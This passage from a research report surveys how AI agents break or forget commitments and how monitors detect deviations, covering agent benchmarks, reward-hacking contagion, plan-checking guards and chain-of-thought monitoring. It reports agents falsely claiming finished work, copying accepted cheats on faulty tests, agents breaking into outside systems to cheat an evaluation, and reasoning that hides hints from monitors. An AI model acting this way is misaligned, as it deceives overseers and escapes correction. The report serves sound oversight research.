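- it did not publicly revise, withdraw or renegotiate the plan before buying.

Under the rule, vague or tentative statements and private notes don't count as commitments. The rule resembles the duty in joint intentions theory to tell teammates when a shared goal is impossible.

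A monitor can apply this rule using only the public messages and the final purchases, without knowing what the agent was thinking or who gained. It still has to decide which statements were specific enough to rely on, which isn't always obvious. Yao and colleagues checked the language model that applied the rule against human coding of 40 rounds. The humans found abandonment in eight rounds and the model found it in nine. Their reported agreement implies that only six rounds were on both lists, so the model missed two that the humans had found and flagged three that they had not.

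Abandonment was much more common in rounds that went badly:

| Outcome of the round | Share of rounds with abandonment |
|---|---|
| Best possible joint result | 7.4% |
| Lower joint result | 20.8% |
| Combined order exceeded the stock | 41.7% |

Even so, nearly a quarter of the abandoned moves were in rounds where the pair achieved the best possible joint result. Some of those changes may have been improvements that the partner would have accepted, though the agent should still have mentioned them. Others may have shifted points from one agent to the other, since the best joint result could favour either.

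Giving agents more information did little to make them keep their agreements. Yao and colleagues ran extra games between GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in which both agents could see each other's projects from the start. The share of rounds in which the agents had incompatible beliefs about the game fell from 37.5% to 1.0%, but abandonment fell only from 14.8% to 13.8%. Misunderstanding what their partners needed therefore can't explain most of the abandonment in these games.

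Under this rule, an agent gets the label if it changes its move without timely notice, even if it had a good reason or the change was harmless. A selfish change announced in time does not get the label. The rule suits a monitor that mainly needs to know whether partners can plan around one another. A monitor that also needs to detect exploitation has to check who gained, as in the classification by Shi and colleagues.

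The rule would be better if it excused a change only when the partner hears about it while it can still change its own order. In the stone game described earlier, the agent that had proposed the split openly went back on it in its last message, after its partner had settled on its own share. Read literally, the rule might excuse the agent because it revised its plan in public before buying, but Yao and colleagues give this as an example of abandonment.

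## Language-model agents keeping and dropping promises in shared work

In a trading game, an agent can earn points by breaking an agreement, so it makes sense to ask who gained. In office and coding work, AI agents often break promises even when they have nothing to gain. They may lose track of a promise, drop it because the wrong colleague told them to, or never have had a way to keep it.

### Two programmers and one program

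*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 programming tasks. In each task, the two agents had to add different features to the same open-source program. They worked on separate copies (branches) and could exchange messages but not see each other's code. Software then merged their changes, and the pair succeeded if the result passed the tests for both features. The features were always compatible, but in 77% of the tasks the researchers' own separate solutions conflicted when merged. For comparison, a single agent had to add both features.

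| Model | Success, one agent | Success, two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 6% | 5% |

Across all five models, pairs completed 46% fewer tasks than single agents. Messages made almost no difference to the success rate, which averaged 17.1% with them and 17.6% without. They reduced clashes between edits, because the agents told each other which lines they would change. But the agents often didn't discuss what the code should do. In one task, a new setting was supposed to be off by default, and one agent reported it as on. Neither agent caught the mistake in ten messages.

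The researchers read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause:

- *Wrong expectations (42%).* An agent heard what its partner was doing but carried on as if the partner weren't doing it.
- *Commitment (32%).* An agent didn't do what it had promised, or the pair never set up a promise that the partner could check.
- *Communication (26%).* For example, an agent asked its partner to choose between two designs and got no answer.

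With 50 runs, the true share for commitment could be from about 21% to 46%. The share of plainly broken promises may be lower, since the category also includes promises that were merely hard to check. The two agents succeeded or failed together, so neither gained anything by breaking a promise, except perhaps less work.

*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excluded 183 of the 652 tasks as broken. If no agent could have passed those tasks, the success rates above are too low for both single agents and pairs, but the relative drop is the same.

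### Code that is missing after the merge

In one of the failed runs, an agent told its partner, "I will add bypass check at lines 100–104", and said the check would come first in a particular function. It later reported the work as done, with a check mark. The partner relied on this report, but the bypass check was missing after the merge.

Khatua and colleagues count this as a broken commitment. The partner had only the messages as evidence, and they fit at least three explanations: the agent never wrote the check, it wrote the check but later removed it for a good reason without saying so, or the merge removed it. A merge did remove code in another run, where one agent added some functions and its partner rewrote the code around them. The software merged the two versions without reporting a conflict, and the functions were lost.

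A monitor that can read the first agent's branch can distinguish these cases. If no version of the branch ever contained the check, the agent's report that it had finished was false. If the agent added the check and later removed it, the monitor should look for a reason. If the check is still there, the agent kept its promise. The partner could have had similar evidence if the agent had pasted the new lines into its message, as Khatua and colleagues suggest.

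Newer models have the same difficulty. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on pairs of tasks that required changes to the same code that looked incompatible. A single agent given both tasks succeeded 62% of the time. Two agents working simultaneously, neither aware of the other, succeeded 16% of the time. Letting them communicate raised this to 20–32%, depending on the method.

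The agents in this study often tried to keep their agreements and still failed. Some pairs agreed on a correct joint design, but their edits clashed because the two agents used different variable names or quotation marks. In other pairs, each agent left the merging to its partner. An unfulfilled promise is therefore weak evidence that the agent didn't try.

Letting the agents take turns raised the success rate to 54%, but in 23% of hand-offs on these tasks, the second agent overwrote its predecessor's work. After an overwrite, the first agent's feature passed its tests in 37% of runs, compared with 73% when the second agent left the work alone. Overwriting creates another way to blame the wrong agent, since a monitor that looked only at the final code would blame the first agent for missing work that the second had deleted.

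Showing agents the history of earlier edits doubled the rate of overwriting across both kinds of task in the study, from 15% to 30% of hand-offs. In the transcripts, agents often appeared to compare the earlier edits with their own instructions and mistake those edits for failed attempts at their own task. In effect, they raised false alarms because they didn't know what their predecessor had promised to do.

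Better organisation can recover some of the lost success. In Du and colleagues' system, when something goes wrong, agents propose rules, such as requiring a review before anyone changes shared code, and software enforces the rules the team adopts. On 47 CooperBench tasks, pairs working this way completed 28, while a single agent with the same model completed 26. This difference is too small to show that pairs are better, but they were no longer clearly worse. In a separate test, new team members scored 25% for correct program behaviour with no inherited rules, 35% when they could read the old team's rules, and 41% when software also enforced them.

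### Who may cancel a promise

Sometimes an agent drops a promise because someone told it to. Wei and colleagues tested whether AI assistants know who can cancel a promise. Suppose an assistant in a team chat promises Alice that it will book a meeting room once the agenda is final, and Bob then says not to bother. Under the creditor rule, which follows Singh's account of release, only Alice, someone she has named to decide, or someone the operator's policy authorises can cancel the promise. Rank doesn't matter, so even Alice's manager can't cancel it by default.

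The assistant's promise had the same wording in every version of a task. The researchers varied what happened next in fifteen ways:

| What happens after the promise | Conditions | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody cancels | 1 | Keep the promise |
| Alice cancels, directly or by a hint | 2 | Drop it |
| A colleague Alice has put in charge cancels, directly or by a hint | 2 | Drop it and tell Alice |
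| Another colleague cancels, directly or by a hint | 2 | Keep it |
| Alice's manager cancels, directly or by a hint | 2 | Keep it |
| A bot cancels | 1 | Keep it |
| A colleague or the manager says that Alice has cancelled | 2 | Ask Alice |
| Alice cancels, then a colleague says to go ahead after all | 1 | Leave it dropped |
| A colleague says, truly or falsely, that the action is impossible | 2 | Check the claim |

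An agent can make two opposite errors here. It can drop a promise on the wrong person's word, or carry out a promise that the right person has already cancelled. An agent that never drops promises avoids the first error, and one that always drops them avoids the second, so the researchers measured both. Half of the runs included a written policy, which said that only the requester or someone they name may cancel and that the assistant should check other cancellations with the requester. The table gives percentages of runs:

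| Model | Dropped though nobody cancelled (no policy) | Dropped on the wrong person's word: no policy | With policy | Carried out after a valid release: no policy | With policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 | 18 | 13 | 67 | 62 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8 | 19 | 5 | 53 | 43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 61 | 56 | 32 | 25 |
| gpt-6-luna | 36 | 58 | 24 | 21 | 49 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31 | 64 | 21 | 4 | 8 |
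| gpt-6.1-sol | 17 | 28 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

(The researchers left the manager's cancellations out of the results without a policy, because it is then unclear whether a manager may cancel.)

The smaller models tended to lose track of cancellations. In one run, an assistant replied to Alice's cancellation, "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday," but booked the room a few turns later. The booking fulfilled its original promise but contradicted its latest announcement, and the assistant gained nothing from it.

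The larger models remembered cancellations but accepted them from almost anyone who gave a direct instruction. Without the policy, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs after a colleague told it to, and gpt-6.1-sol did so in 83%. gpt-6.1-sol's average in the table is much lower because it usually asked Alice first when a colleague only hinted or when the message came from a bot. Letting the smaller models reason before they replied made them behave more like the larger ones. With reasoning, Gemma carried out cancelled promises less often (9% instead of 53%) but obeyed the wrong people more often.

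The written policy largely stopped the larger models from obeying the wrong people, but it did little to help the smaller ones remember valid cancellations, and it made gpt-6-luna carry out cancelled promises more often.

Some correct decisions would have looked wrong to Alice. When the colleague she had put in charge cancelled the request, the assistant was right to drop it. But without the policy, each model told her about this in at most 19% of runs. In the other runs, she would have found no room booked and no explanation. With the policy, gpt-6.1-sol told her in 88% of runs.

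### Keeping a ledger of promises

Wei and colleagues also tested giving the assistants an accurate note of who was owed what. With the note, the assistants wrongly dropped fewer promises, but Gemma carried out cancelled promises in 74% of runs, up from 53%, because the note still listed the promise as open after Alice had cancelled it. Adding her cancellation to the note cut the figure to 32%.

The researchers then let five of the models keep their own ledger. Each entry gave the promise, the creditor, its status and who had last changed it. Without the written policy, Qwen3.5-9B's rate of carrying out cancelled promises fell from 67% to 6%, and only Llama still did this often. But the assistants also recorded cancellations from people who had no right to cancel, in 42% to 85% of the runs where such a person tried, and then often acted on them. The ledger worked best together with the policy,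 as the percentages of fully correct runs show:

| Model | Neither | Ledger only | Policy only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 33 | 44 | 48 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 36 | 35 | 59 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 27 | 35 | 40 |
| gpt-6-luna | 29 | 43 | 49 | 83 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35 | 39 | 63 | 73 |

The benefit of adding a ledger to the policy is clear only for gpt-6-luna. For the other models it could be chance.

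A monitor needs the same ledger to judge a dropped promise. Suppose Bob says not to book the room and the assistant doesn't book it. The assistant is right if Alice had put Bob in charge, or if she had already cancelled the request herself, in which case Bob's message doesn't matter. Otherwise it is wrong. The promise and the missing booking are identical in all three cases, so the monitor has to know who was owed the promise, who else could cancel it, and who did.

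The monitor can use each entry in the assistant's ledger to find the message that changed the promise's status, then check the sender against the policy and Alice's own instructions. It shouldn't trust the entries alone. Without the policy, Gemma recorded a release in 84% of the runs in which someone with no authority tried to cancel, so a monitor that relied on those entries would excuse most of Gemma's wrongful drops.

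A ledger could also separate promises an agent has dropped from ones it has put on hold. When a colleague falsely claimed that an action was impossible, gpt-6.1-sol often checked the claim, asked the colleague about it and waited for an answer. The simulated colleagues never replied, so the researchers had to score these runs as dropped promises, though they point out that a real colleague would have answered.

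### Promises that were empty from the start

An agent can also make a promise it could never have kept. Tang and colleagues call this an empty commitment and distinguish three kinds. The agent may have no tool for the promised action, such as sending an email. It may not be running when the action is due. Or it may promise that a person will do something when it can't commit that person, as in "A colleague will call you back".

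An agent that makes an empty commitment never had a plan it could carry out, so its failure to deliver isn't a change of plan. The commitment isn't necessarily a lie either, because the agent may not believe that what it says is false. Developers rarely tell a model whether it will run again after its reply. When Tang and colleagues put this information in the prompt, the failure rate of four small open models without tools fell from 45.9% to 25.0%, which suggests that ignorance of their set-up caused nearly half of the failures.

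The remaining failures are harder to excuse, since the models had been given the facts, but they don't show an intention to deceive. Small models also lose track of other things they have read, such as Alice's cancellation. Claims like "Done! I've set a reminder", which made up 8.7 percentage points of the original 45.9%, are more serious because the agent can see that it made no such tool call.

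Punishing an agent for an empty promise, one it has no means to keep, won't enable it to keep the next one. Giving the models a scheduling tool reduced failures to 14.8%, but they still didn't use the tool for 7.6% of the promises that needed it. The agent could have kept those promises, but a monitor can catch them as early as empty ones by looking for the missing tool call.

Tang and colleagues also tried two stronger remedies. Telling the models exactly which promises to avoid cut failures to about 5% when the models had no tools, but when they had a scheduler, it increased refusals of requests they could have fulfilled by 8.8 points. Checking each reply and having the model rewrite the faulty ones cut failures to about 3% and increased these refusals by only 0.8 points.

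These rates depend on an automated checker that was stricter than human readers. If every reply the readers would have passed counted as acceptable, the original failure rate would still be at least 31.5%.

### What it costs to accept a cheat

Other agents on a team can see which broken promises a monitor excuses, and it might excuse most of them because so many are innocent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how other agents respond when the monitor accepts a cheat.

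Agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. They were instructed not to write code just to satisfy the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. They could pass the faulty test only by cheating. These agents broke an instruction rather than a plan of their own, but excusing a broken plan could have similar effects.

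Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated in 7% of cases when working alone. In teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier submissions, which software had marked as accepted if they passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

The agents often said they copied a cheat because the test had accepted it. This was much the same mistake as the assistants made when they let Bob cancel Alice's request, because an automated test has no authority to waive the rules. But even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all of the cheats, 34% of the agents who saw one still cheated. A teammate's cheat also shows other agents how to pass the faulty test, and they still know how if the cheat is later rejected.

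In another experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, but only 68% did so when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater. These rates can be used to estimate roughly how copying changes the threshold for sanctions. Suppose a false alarm and a single excused cheat each do 1 unit of harm, so the monitor should sanction when the probability of cheating is above 0.5. If three teammates read the record, excusing a cheat instead of reversing it leads to 3 × (0.96 − 0.68) = 0.84 more cheats on average. Excusing a cheat then does 1.84 units of harm, and the threshold falls to 1/2.84, or about 0.35.

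Warnings from honest teammates helped most when nobody had accepted the cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record showed no verdict, compared with 82% if it showed the cheat as accepted. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no verdicts, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

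The spread of cheating was limited. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%), but most of this difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A monitor should therefore test how readily its own agents copy cheating before deciding how much harm an excused cheat does.

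### When nobody checks the whole

A team could protect itself if its members checked one another's work. Kaminka and Tambe showed that, under certain conditions, teammates who all monitor one another can detect every disagreement. But Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that AI agents check less when they work in a team.

In their main experiment, the researchers had agents build a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient below $1,000. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model.

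The teams' programs generally missed more sepsis cases than a single agent's. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower with Claude Mythos Preview and 36 points lower with Claude Opus 4.7, but only about 1 point lower with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between team and single agent, at 3 points. A monitor therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how its model behaves alone, or from the same team's record on another task.

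The teams may have done worse on the sepsis task because they were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, to notice that it missed patients, or to fix it when they did notice. In the transcripts, differences in these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap. This evidence is limited because a language model that knew how each run had ended labelled the transcripts, and because the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap on the recommender task for only one of the five models.

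This could happen without any of the programmers breaking a promise. Each could finish its assigned part and leave someone else to deal with the patients the complete program missed. A monitor that only compared each agent's work with its assignment might have found nothing wrong.

Having teammates review one another's parts didn't reliably help, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems in the whole program. The most reliable remedy combined a safety document from the manager with one programmer who was responsible for the whole program's safety and could change any part of it.

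## Automated monitors and the explanations AI agents give

Developers can check an agent's work without relying on its teammates by putting a monitoring program between the agent and its tools. The program can inspect each action before it takes effect and compare it with an approved plan. It can also use the agent's account of what it is doing, which may include its written reasoning and its reports about itself.

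### Checking each step against a plan

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, built a monitor that checks both the plan and the actions. In their main example, a customer asks an airline's AI agent to cancel a reservation. The agent must first check that the customer hasn't already taken any of the flights, and it may cancel only within 24 hours of booking. Soteria works as follows:

1. The researchers turn the airline's written policy into logical rules with a language model's help, then check them by hand. One rule requires a check for flown flights before every cancellation.
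2. The agent writes its plan as a flowchart. It might look up the reservation, work out how long ago the customer booked, and then cancel or refuse.
3. A verification program examines every path through the flowchart before the agent does anything. It rejects this plan for skipping the check for flown flights, and the agent tries to repair it.
4. As the agent works, Soteria compares each proposed action with the rules and blocks any that would break one. The agent can then look for another route in the flowchart.

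He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.6 completed a task without breaking a rule:

| Type of task | Tasks | Best of four alternatives | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline reservations | 50 | 56% | 88% |
| Retail orders | 114 | 47% | 90% |
| Files and documents | 43 | 12% | 19% |

No model broke a rule under Soteria, but Soteria blocks whatever breaks its rules, and the researchers scored the agents by those same rules. They also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results. The success rates are better evidence, because to succeed an agent also had to produce the right outcome.

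Approving a plan in advance did not always stop agents from breaking the rules. When the researchers kept the plan checks but turned off the blocking, GPT-5.4-mini still broke a rule in 20% of the airline tasks and Gemini 3 Flash in 42%.

Checking the plan does help with omissions, which a monitor can't catch by looking at one action at a time. For example, one rule requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. If the agent never does, no single action breaks the rule. Soteria checks that every successful path through the plan includes the required step, and checks at the end that the agent has done it.

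### Guidance or strict enforcement

Soteria can treat the plan as guidance or enforce it strictly. Suppose a customer says, "Cancel reservation RES123 and also look up reservation RES456", but the plan covers only the cancellation. Just before cancelling, the agent looks up the other reservation. Soteria blocks the lookup in strict mode because it isn't the next step in the plan, but allows it in guided mode because it breaks no rule. The results above are for guided mode.

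Strict mode therefore raises a false alarm about a harmless deviation that the customer asked for. In guided mode, by contrast, Soteria would allow the agent to book a flight that nobody had requested, as long as the booking met the airline's rules. He and colleagues recommend strict mode for high-stakes work where any departure from the plan is unacceptable.

An agent under strict enforcement needs a way to change its plan when it learns something new. In the airline and retail tasks, Soteria has the agent write a new plan after each customer message, so a new request can lead to a newly approved plan. The extra planning raised the average cost of an airline task with GPT-5.4-mini from about 3 cents to 12.5 cents.

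### When the world changes after planning

Following an approved plan can also be a mistake if circumstances have changed. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how often safeguards against this mistake block harmless actions. In one example, an agent reads that a dataset has passed its validation tests and decides to release it for general use. Before the agent acts, another program updates the record, either to add a routine audit entry or to report that the data have now failed validation. In both cases, the record's version number rises from 17 to 18.

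The researchers created matching harmless and harmful changes for sixteen operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting someone access. They made each change just before the agent's action took effect in a database, then compared three guards:

| Guard | Blocks the action if | Harmless changes that led to a block | Unlisted hazards stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Anything in the system has changed | 100% | 3 of 5 |
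| Version | The record the agent read has changed | 80% | 3 of 5 |
| Condition | The action no longer meets its listed safety conditions | 0% | 0 of 5 |

Each guard was tested on 1,600 harmless changes. All three guards blocked every action that had become unsafe under the listed conditions. Without a guard, 45.5% of all actions in the test were unsafe.

The 80% figure depends on the design of the test, because the version guard blocks actions after any change to the record, and four fifths of the harmless changes changed the record. In a more realistic test, sixteen programs made changes at random times. The version guard blocked harmless actions in 4.8% of attempts when 10% of the changes were harmless, and in 45.5% when 70% were.

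The condition guard is the most precise, but it protects only against hazards that its designers listed. The last column of the table covers five unlisted hazards, such as a new job starting to use a file that the agent is about to delete, and the condition guard let the agent go ahead every time. A monitor could combine the two approaches by blocking an action when a listed condition fails and asking for a second look when only the version has changed. It would still miss two of the five hazards, because those changes were stored elsewhere and didn't affect the version number.

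A version guard also requires the number of the version the agent saw. When Zheng and colleagues took this number from the agent's own proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe changes. The model Phi-4-mini gave the wrong number in 43.7% of its proposals, and sometimes that number happened to match the new version. When the system itself recorded what the agent had read, there were no unsafe changes. A monitor should likewise keep its own record of the information an agent had.

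After a justified block, small open models tried the same unsafe action again 48.2% of the time when the guard reported only that the version had changed and gave them a possibly outdated copy of the record. The rate fell to 1.6% when the guard reported which condition had failed and the current value. A second attempt is therefore weak evidence of bad faith unless the monitor has explained the first block.

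### Why most alerts are false

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, applied general safety rules to recorded runs by AI agents. The rules flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be from 22.0% to 37.8%.

Suppose a monitor with this false-alarm rate watches 10,000 runs, of which 1% involve defection, and catches every defection:

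| | Runs | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Defection | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,900 | about 2,900 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 3,000 |

Only about 3% of the alerts are real, even though the monitor misses nothing. Under the threshold rule from the start of the report, an alert alone justifies a sanction only if a miss is at least 29 times as bad as a false alarm. The monitor could still pause the agent and ask for an explanation, which does much less harm if the agent is honest.

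The false-alarm rate would have to be about 1% for half of the alerts to be real. Developers need a large test to establish a rate that low. Even if a monitor flagged none of 123 harmless runs, its actual false-alarm rate could be above 2%.

Asking for explanations reduces false alarms. In the report's opening example, a check rejected the explanations of 10% of honest agents and 70% of defectors. Applying it to the 3,000 alerts would leave about 290 honest agents and 70 defectors under suspicion. Defectors would then make up 19% of those flagged, up from 3%, but the monitor would clear the other 30 defectors.

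### What written reasoning reveals

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. This *chain of thought* can give a monitor an explanation that the agent didn't prepare in response to an accusation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers at several AI companies and research groups, recommends reading this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warns that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed.

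Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning shows the real cause of its answer by planting a cause themselves. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a model answers a multiple-choice question, then gets it again with a note saying that a Stanford professor favours a different answer, which the researchers picked at random. If the model switches to that answer, the note probably influenced it. Researchers then usually check whether the reasoning mentions the note.

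Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, reports that reasoning models disclose the hints they use in only 25–39% of tests. If a similar rate applied to the hidden causes of defection, innocent-looking reasoning would appear in 61–75% of defections and nearly all honest deviations, so it would be only weak evidence that an agent had not defected. It would lower a 32% probability of defection, as in the opening example, only to between 22% and 26%.

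However, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, the professor's opinion might lead a model to reconsider an option, and the model might then write down the arguments that led to its answer. A model might also mention a hint that had no effect on its answer. Counting mentions can therefore make reasoning look less or more faithful than it is.

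A monitor also needs more than faithful reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work showing that a model can appear faithful but be hard to monitor because it leaves out important factors. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the same answer. Several leading models scored highly on difficult tasks, but these scores describe their ordinary behaviour, not what they would do if they were trying to hide something.

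Task difficulty may explain why these results are more encouraging than the ones with hints. A model can adopt a professor's answer without working anything out, but it may need to write down the steps of a hard problem to solve it. If so, a model's written reasoning should reveal more when it carries out a complicated scheme than when it gives in to a simple temptation.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, found that monitors did better when they read an agent's reasoning than when they saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Monitors also improved when researchers asked the agent follow-up questions and let the monitor read the reasoning behind its answers. This supports asking an agent about a suspicious deviation before deciding what to do.

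Scores for such monitors are somewhat uncertain because researchers need to know what the agent really did to calculate them. A LessWrong post on evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability notes that researchers often have to infer this from the agent's output using rough rules. If they mislabel an honest run as misbehaviour, a monitor that correctly clears the agent is scored as having missed a case.

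Written reasoning may also become less useful to monitors as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also reports that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers therefore need to retest a monitor whenever they change the model being monitored. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

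An agent's reasoning can help detect misbehaviour only if somebody is reading it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), they were looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation. *Do AI models want to be monitored?* notes that nobody was running chain-of-thought monitors on the evaluations involved, and that nobody discovered the misbehaviour until after the agents had compromised outside systems.

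### Training agents to report themselves

Developers can also train a model to report when it has departed from its instructions. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog describes training GPT-4.1 to report its own attacks, which reduced the number that succeeded undetected. The model still carried out attacks when prompted to, so the training gave the monitor more information but did not improve the model's behavior.

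Training the model to ignore malicious instructions also reduced undetected attacks, but the share of harmless system instructions it followed fell from 97% to 4%. This is hardly an improvement for a monitor, since such an agent would create many new deviations to investigate.

In 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed a related method called *confessions*, in which a model writes a separate report about its work. Training rewards this report only for honesty, so the model doesn't lose reward for admitting a fault. An agent that expects a sanction for every admission, by contrast, has a reason to keep quiet.

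An admission is easier to check than a clean report, because a monitor can look at the specific test an agent says it skipped but may have to check all of the agent's work if it says everything is fine. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* makes this argument, but accepts that training can still help while models are bad at predicting which false statements will go undetected. In the noisy games described earlier, people's admissions were also much better evidence than their denials.

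Even an honest agent can't report a departure it hasn't noticed. An assistant that has forgotten its promise to Alice may sincerely say that it did everything she asked. Self-reports are therefore likely to reveal deliberate violations more reliably than forgotten promises or misread instructions.

### Translating internal activity into text

A monitor with access to a model's internal workings can look for thoughts the model didn't write down. While a model runs, it represents information as long lists of numbers called *activations*. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used two copies of a language model to put activations into words. One copy writes a description of the activations, and the other tries to reconstruct the original numbers from that description alone. The researchers trained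 both copies to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible.

Researchers used this method when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some cases the translations indicated that the model believed it was being tested, although it hadn't said so. They supported their findings with other methods. In a separate test, AI investigators with access to such translations were better at examining a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned.

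According to Lindsey, it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly because written reasoning may come to reveal less. One reason not to make translations the main safeguard is that the training rewards descriptions from which the second copy can rebuild the activations, and doesn't directly reward truthful ones. A person may misread such a description, or it may contain false claims. A monitor that sanctioned an agent because of one sentence in a translation would be relying on another model's account of the agent's thoughts.

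Simpler tools detect one signal in a model's activations instead of describing the activations. Goodfire found a signal that accompanies reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task) and built detectors that pick it up while the model is running. Such a detector could help a monitor choose which runs to examine more closely, but it wouldn't show why an agent changed its plan.

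Mickens (2026), in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, argues that no safeguard of this kind can be completely sound, because a model computes with numbers and some information may be lost when these are translated into words. He recommends also tracking where the model's data goes and deciding in advance which parts of a system it must never affect. An agent could then give any explanation and still be unable to change, for example, the records used to audit it.

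### Making an explanation checkable

A monitor can learn more from an explanation if it decides beforehand what evidence would count against that explanation. Suppose an agent has approval to delete an old file but moves it to an archive instead, saying that another program started using the file at 9:40 that morning.

The explanation is more useful if the agent gives it before moving the file. The monitor can then check the reason in time to stop the move, and the agent can't adapt its story to what happened afterwards. But an early explanation may still be false. Agents in the game experiments often announced moves that differed from their private plans.

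The agent should also cite facts that the monitor can check. For example, the monitor can look in the system's log to see whether a program opened the file at 9:40, and whether the agent had seen that entry before it changed its plan. An explanation like "Archiving seemed safer" gives the monitor nothing to look up. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the log, for the same reason that a guard shouldn't rely on the agent's version number.

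An agent may cite a true fact that isn't its real reason, so its explanation should also predict what it will do next. If the new program is the reason, the agent should archive other files that are in use and delete those that aren't. A monitor can test a software agent without waiting for such cases by copying the system, removing the program that uses the file and running the agent again, much as researchers add and remove a professor's hint.

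Suppose the agent archives the file in nine of ten runs when the program is present and in one of ten when it isn't. Then the program clearly affects its choice. If the agent archives the file in nine of ten runs either way, the program probably isn't why it changed its plan. The monitor needs several runs because language models don't always make the same choice in the same situation. It should also ask about other reasons before accusing the agent of lying, since an agent with two good reasons to keep a file would still keep it after the monitor removed one.

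## Declared plans in practice: flights and military exercises

Air traffic controllers and defence ministries have monitored declared plans for decades, with lives at stake. They cannot rerun a flight or a troop movement to test an explanation, as a monitor can with a software agent. Airlines file a plan for each flight, and controllers check that the aircraft keeps to the route they have approved. Many states notify one another of large military exercises and can demand an explanation of unusual troop movements. Pilots and controllers both want to avoid collisions, but a state that moves troops to a border may have good reason to hide why.

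### How far off course is too far

A controller gives each aircraft a *clearance*, which sets its route, height or speed. No aircraft follows its clearance exactly. *Investigating Conformance Monitoring Issues in Air Traffic Control Using Fault Detection Approaches* (Reynolds and Hansman, 2003) compared two airliners on the same stretch of route. A Boeing 737 of 1960s design strayed by more than 2.5 nautical miles, while a 1990s Airbus A320 stayed within 0.4. A monitor therefore has to allow for ordinary deviations, but the more it allows, the longer it takes to detect a real departure.

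Suppose an aircraft flying at 425 knots turns 10° off its route. It moves away from the route at 425 × sin 10°, or about 74 knots, which is a nautical mile every 49 seconds. Reynolds and Hansman calculated how long the monitoring tools of the time would take to notice:

| Tool | Allowed distance from the route | Time to detect a 10° turn |
|---|---|---|
| Precision Runway Monitor (landings, at 140 knots) | 700 feet | 25 seconds |
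| Flight Progress Monitor (in development) | 1 nautical mile | 50 seconds |
| User Request Evaluation Tool | 2.5 nautical miles | 125 seconds |
| Canadian Automated Air Traffic System | 4 nautical miles | 200 seconds |
| US Host Computer System | 8 nautical miles | 390 seconds |

A gentle drift takes much longer to show. At 2° off course, the same aircraft would take more than half an hour to get 8 nautical miles from its route.

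### A limit based on the risk of collision

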